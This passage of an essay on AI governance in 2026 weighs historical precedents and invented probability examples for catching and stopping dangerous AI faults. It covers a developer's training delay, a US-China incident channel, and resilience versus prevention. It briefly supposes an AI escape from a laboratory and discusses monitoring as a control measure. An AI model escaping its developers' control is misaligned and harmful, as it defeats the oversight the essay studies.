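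Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay happened, since only Anthropic knew the original date and only it will decide when the work is good enough. The author still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic reported one of more than a month in its stock market listing prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Securities law is an odd way to verify a safety measure, but it may be the best one available for now. It can show whether Anthropic lied about a delay, but not whether six weeks were enough.

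Anthropic has also adopted a rule that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research is exempt as safety work. A law would at least give someone outside the company a say in that decision.

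Developers stopped voluntarily several times in 2026, even though they lost something by it and some people had expected competition to prevent any such stop. But the longest known delay in training lasted only weeks, no outsider set the conditions for restarting, and nobody has seen what a company would do if making its model safe took two years.

### Rivals who see the same danger

Disagreement about who would gain sank the Baruch Plan, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty had the support of both superpowers.

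On September 25, 2026, after a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced that it and China would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. American officials call it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while a Chinese statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". No binding agreement between the two countries limits the AI systems either may build.

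The Cold War gives some reason to take the incident channel seriously. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, and less than two months later they and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests except underground. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments a few months before the hotline agreement, and even then they didn't sign the first treaty limiting their missiles until 1972. Rivals who set up a hotline share a fear of accidents, but they can still disagree about everything else.

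It would be a good sign if China told the United States about an AI escape at a Chinese laboratory before journalists found out, or if the United States told China about one at an American laboratory. A country would be unlikely to admit such a weakness to a competitor unless it thought the danger threatened them both.

American leaders disagree about the danger even among themselves. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, while Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with it. Chinese officials would also find Amodei's own position hard to accept. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) supports coordinating with China on safety while continuing to control chip exports, and says that authoritarian states must not build AI first. A Chinese official could easily conclude that the safety proposals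 are meant to preserve an American lead, as Soviet officials concluded about Baruch's plan.

Amodei also calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour one if every relevant country joined. If he would, rivalry is the main obstacle, and diplomacy could remove it. If he would still refuse, because he thinks AI can be built safely and its benefits are worth having soon, an agreement with China would not change his mind.

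Past success would also be better evidence if AI depended on an input that can be controlled, and if people had time to learn from each failure before the next system arrived. Nuclear controls relied on a controllable input, and AI has one in advanced chips, although controlling chips does little to contain a model once its weights are public. People will have less time to learn from failures if other developers speed up as much as METR found that Anthropic had.

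### Whether one condition can make up for another

AI does not fully meet any of the four conditions. This would be more discouraging if a technology needed all of them, but the earlier cases suggest that it does not.

| Case | Small failures seen | Examiners with power | Producers stopped in time | Rival states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Aviation | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
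| American nuclear power after 1979 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Not needed |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | No | No | Yes | In public only |
| CFCs | No | Partly | No | Yes |

These entries are rough, and a historian of any one case might change one or two. Each case counts as a success by some standard, but none has a plain "yes" in every column. The biologists stopped even though they had no accidents to learn from and no inspectors. CFC makers stopped only when governments made them, but the damage was slow enough for that to work.

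Meeting any one of the four conditions may not be enough. Suppose each has an independent 70% chance of working when a dangerous fault appears in an AI model. If only one has to work, the chance of dealing with the fault is 1 − 0.3^4, or about 99%. If all four have to work, it is 0.7^4, or about 24%. People who agree on every fact about AI's institutions could still reach opposite conclusions about the outlook because they make different assumptions about how the conditions combine.

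A single company seems to fall in between. Someone has to notice the fault, and then either the developer or an examiner with the power to order it has to stop the model. If noticing the fault, the developer stopping the model and the examiner stopping it each have the same 70% chance, the chance that somebody stops the model is 91%, and the chance that somebody both notices the fault and stops the model is 64%. Raising the examiner's chance from 70% to 90% brings the total to only 68%, while raising the chance of noticing by the same amount brings it to 82%. These figures are invented, but the conclusion does not depend much on them. A strong regulator can make up for a reluctant company, but neither can act on a fault that nobody has noticed. This favors spending on monitoring and compulsory reporting before anything else. It also favors embedded evaluators, who can notice faults even when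 they cannot order anyone to stop.

An agreement between rivals matters more once companies in more than one country can build a dangerous model. If only American companies can, the United States can in principle deal with it alone. If companies in two countries can, both countries have to succeed, and a 64% chance of success in each becomes about a 41% chance that both succeed. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and some measurements put the gap closer to three months. Good domestic rules could therefore replace an international agreement, but probably not for long.

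Yudkowsky and Soares would reject this calculation for superhuman AI because they think only stopping beforehand helps. In their view, one condition cannot substitute for another, and a developer's willingness to stop after an incident is no evidence that it would stop before one. The events of 2026 do not refute this view. Only the GPT-6.1 Astra decision and Anthropic's delay are relevant to it, because only they came before harm.

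### Resilience instead of prevention

All four conditions mostly concern preventing harm or stopping it early. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is the wrong emphasis and would rather make institutions resilient, so that harms do less damage. For example, a hospital with good backups is resilient to ransomware whether or not the attacker used AI. This approach still works after a model's weights are public, and it doesn't require an agreement with China.

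They also argue that trying to prevent the spread of AI can make society more fragile. If a few companies hold all the capable models, a fault in one model affects everybody at once, and defenders elsewhere have less experience and weaker tools. The attack on Hugging Face partly supports this. OpenAI failed to prevent the attack, and Hugging Face stopped it with its own defences days before OpenAI knew about it. Covino and colleagues report that restrictions on the leading closed models hindered that defence, and they recommend giving government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure early access to such models.

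But Hugging Face is an AI company, and few organisations could have done the same. Every hospital, water company and town hall also needs its own funding for resilience, whereas a fix by the developer protects them all. When the danger comes from a handful of developers, prevention is likely to be cheaper than resilience.

The deeper disagreement is about how bad the worst case could be. Suppose there are 100 accidents, of which 99 cause one unit of harm each and one causes 50. Resilience, or better preparation, that cuts the harm from the small accidents by 90% but does nothing about the large one averts about 89 units. Prevention that halves the chance of the large accident averts 25 on average, so resilience is clearly the better choice. If the large accident would cause 1,000 units of harm instead, prevention averts 500 on average, while resilience still averts about 89.

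Narayanan and Kapoor think AI resembles the example in which the worst accident costs 50, and their opponents think it resembles the other example or something much worse. The accidents of 2026 can't settle this, because they were all small, and both sides would expect a run of small accidents first. They do show that the two approaches depend on some of the same information. A hospital preparing for attacks by AI agents needs to know what those agents did to other organisations, and the Australian government had to wait about three months to find out.
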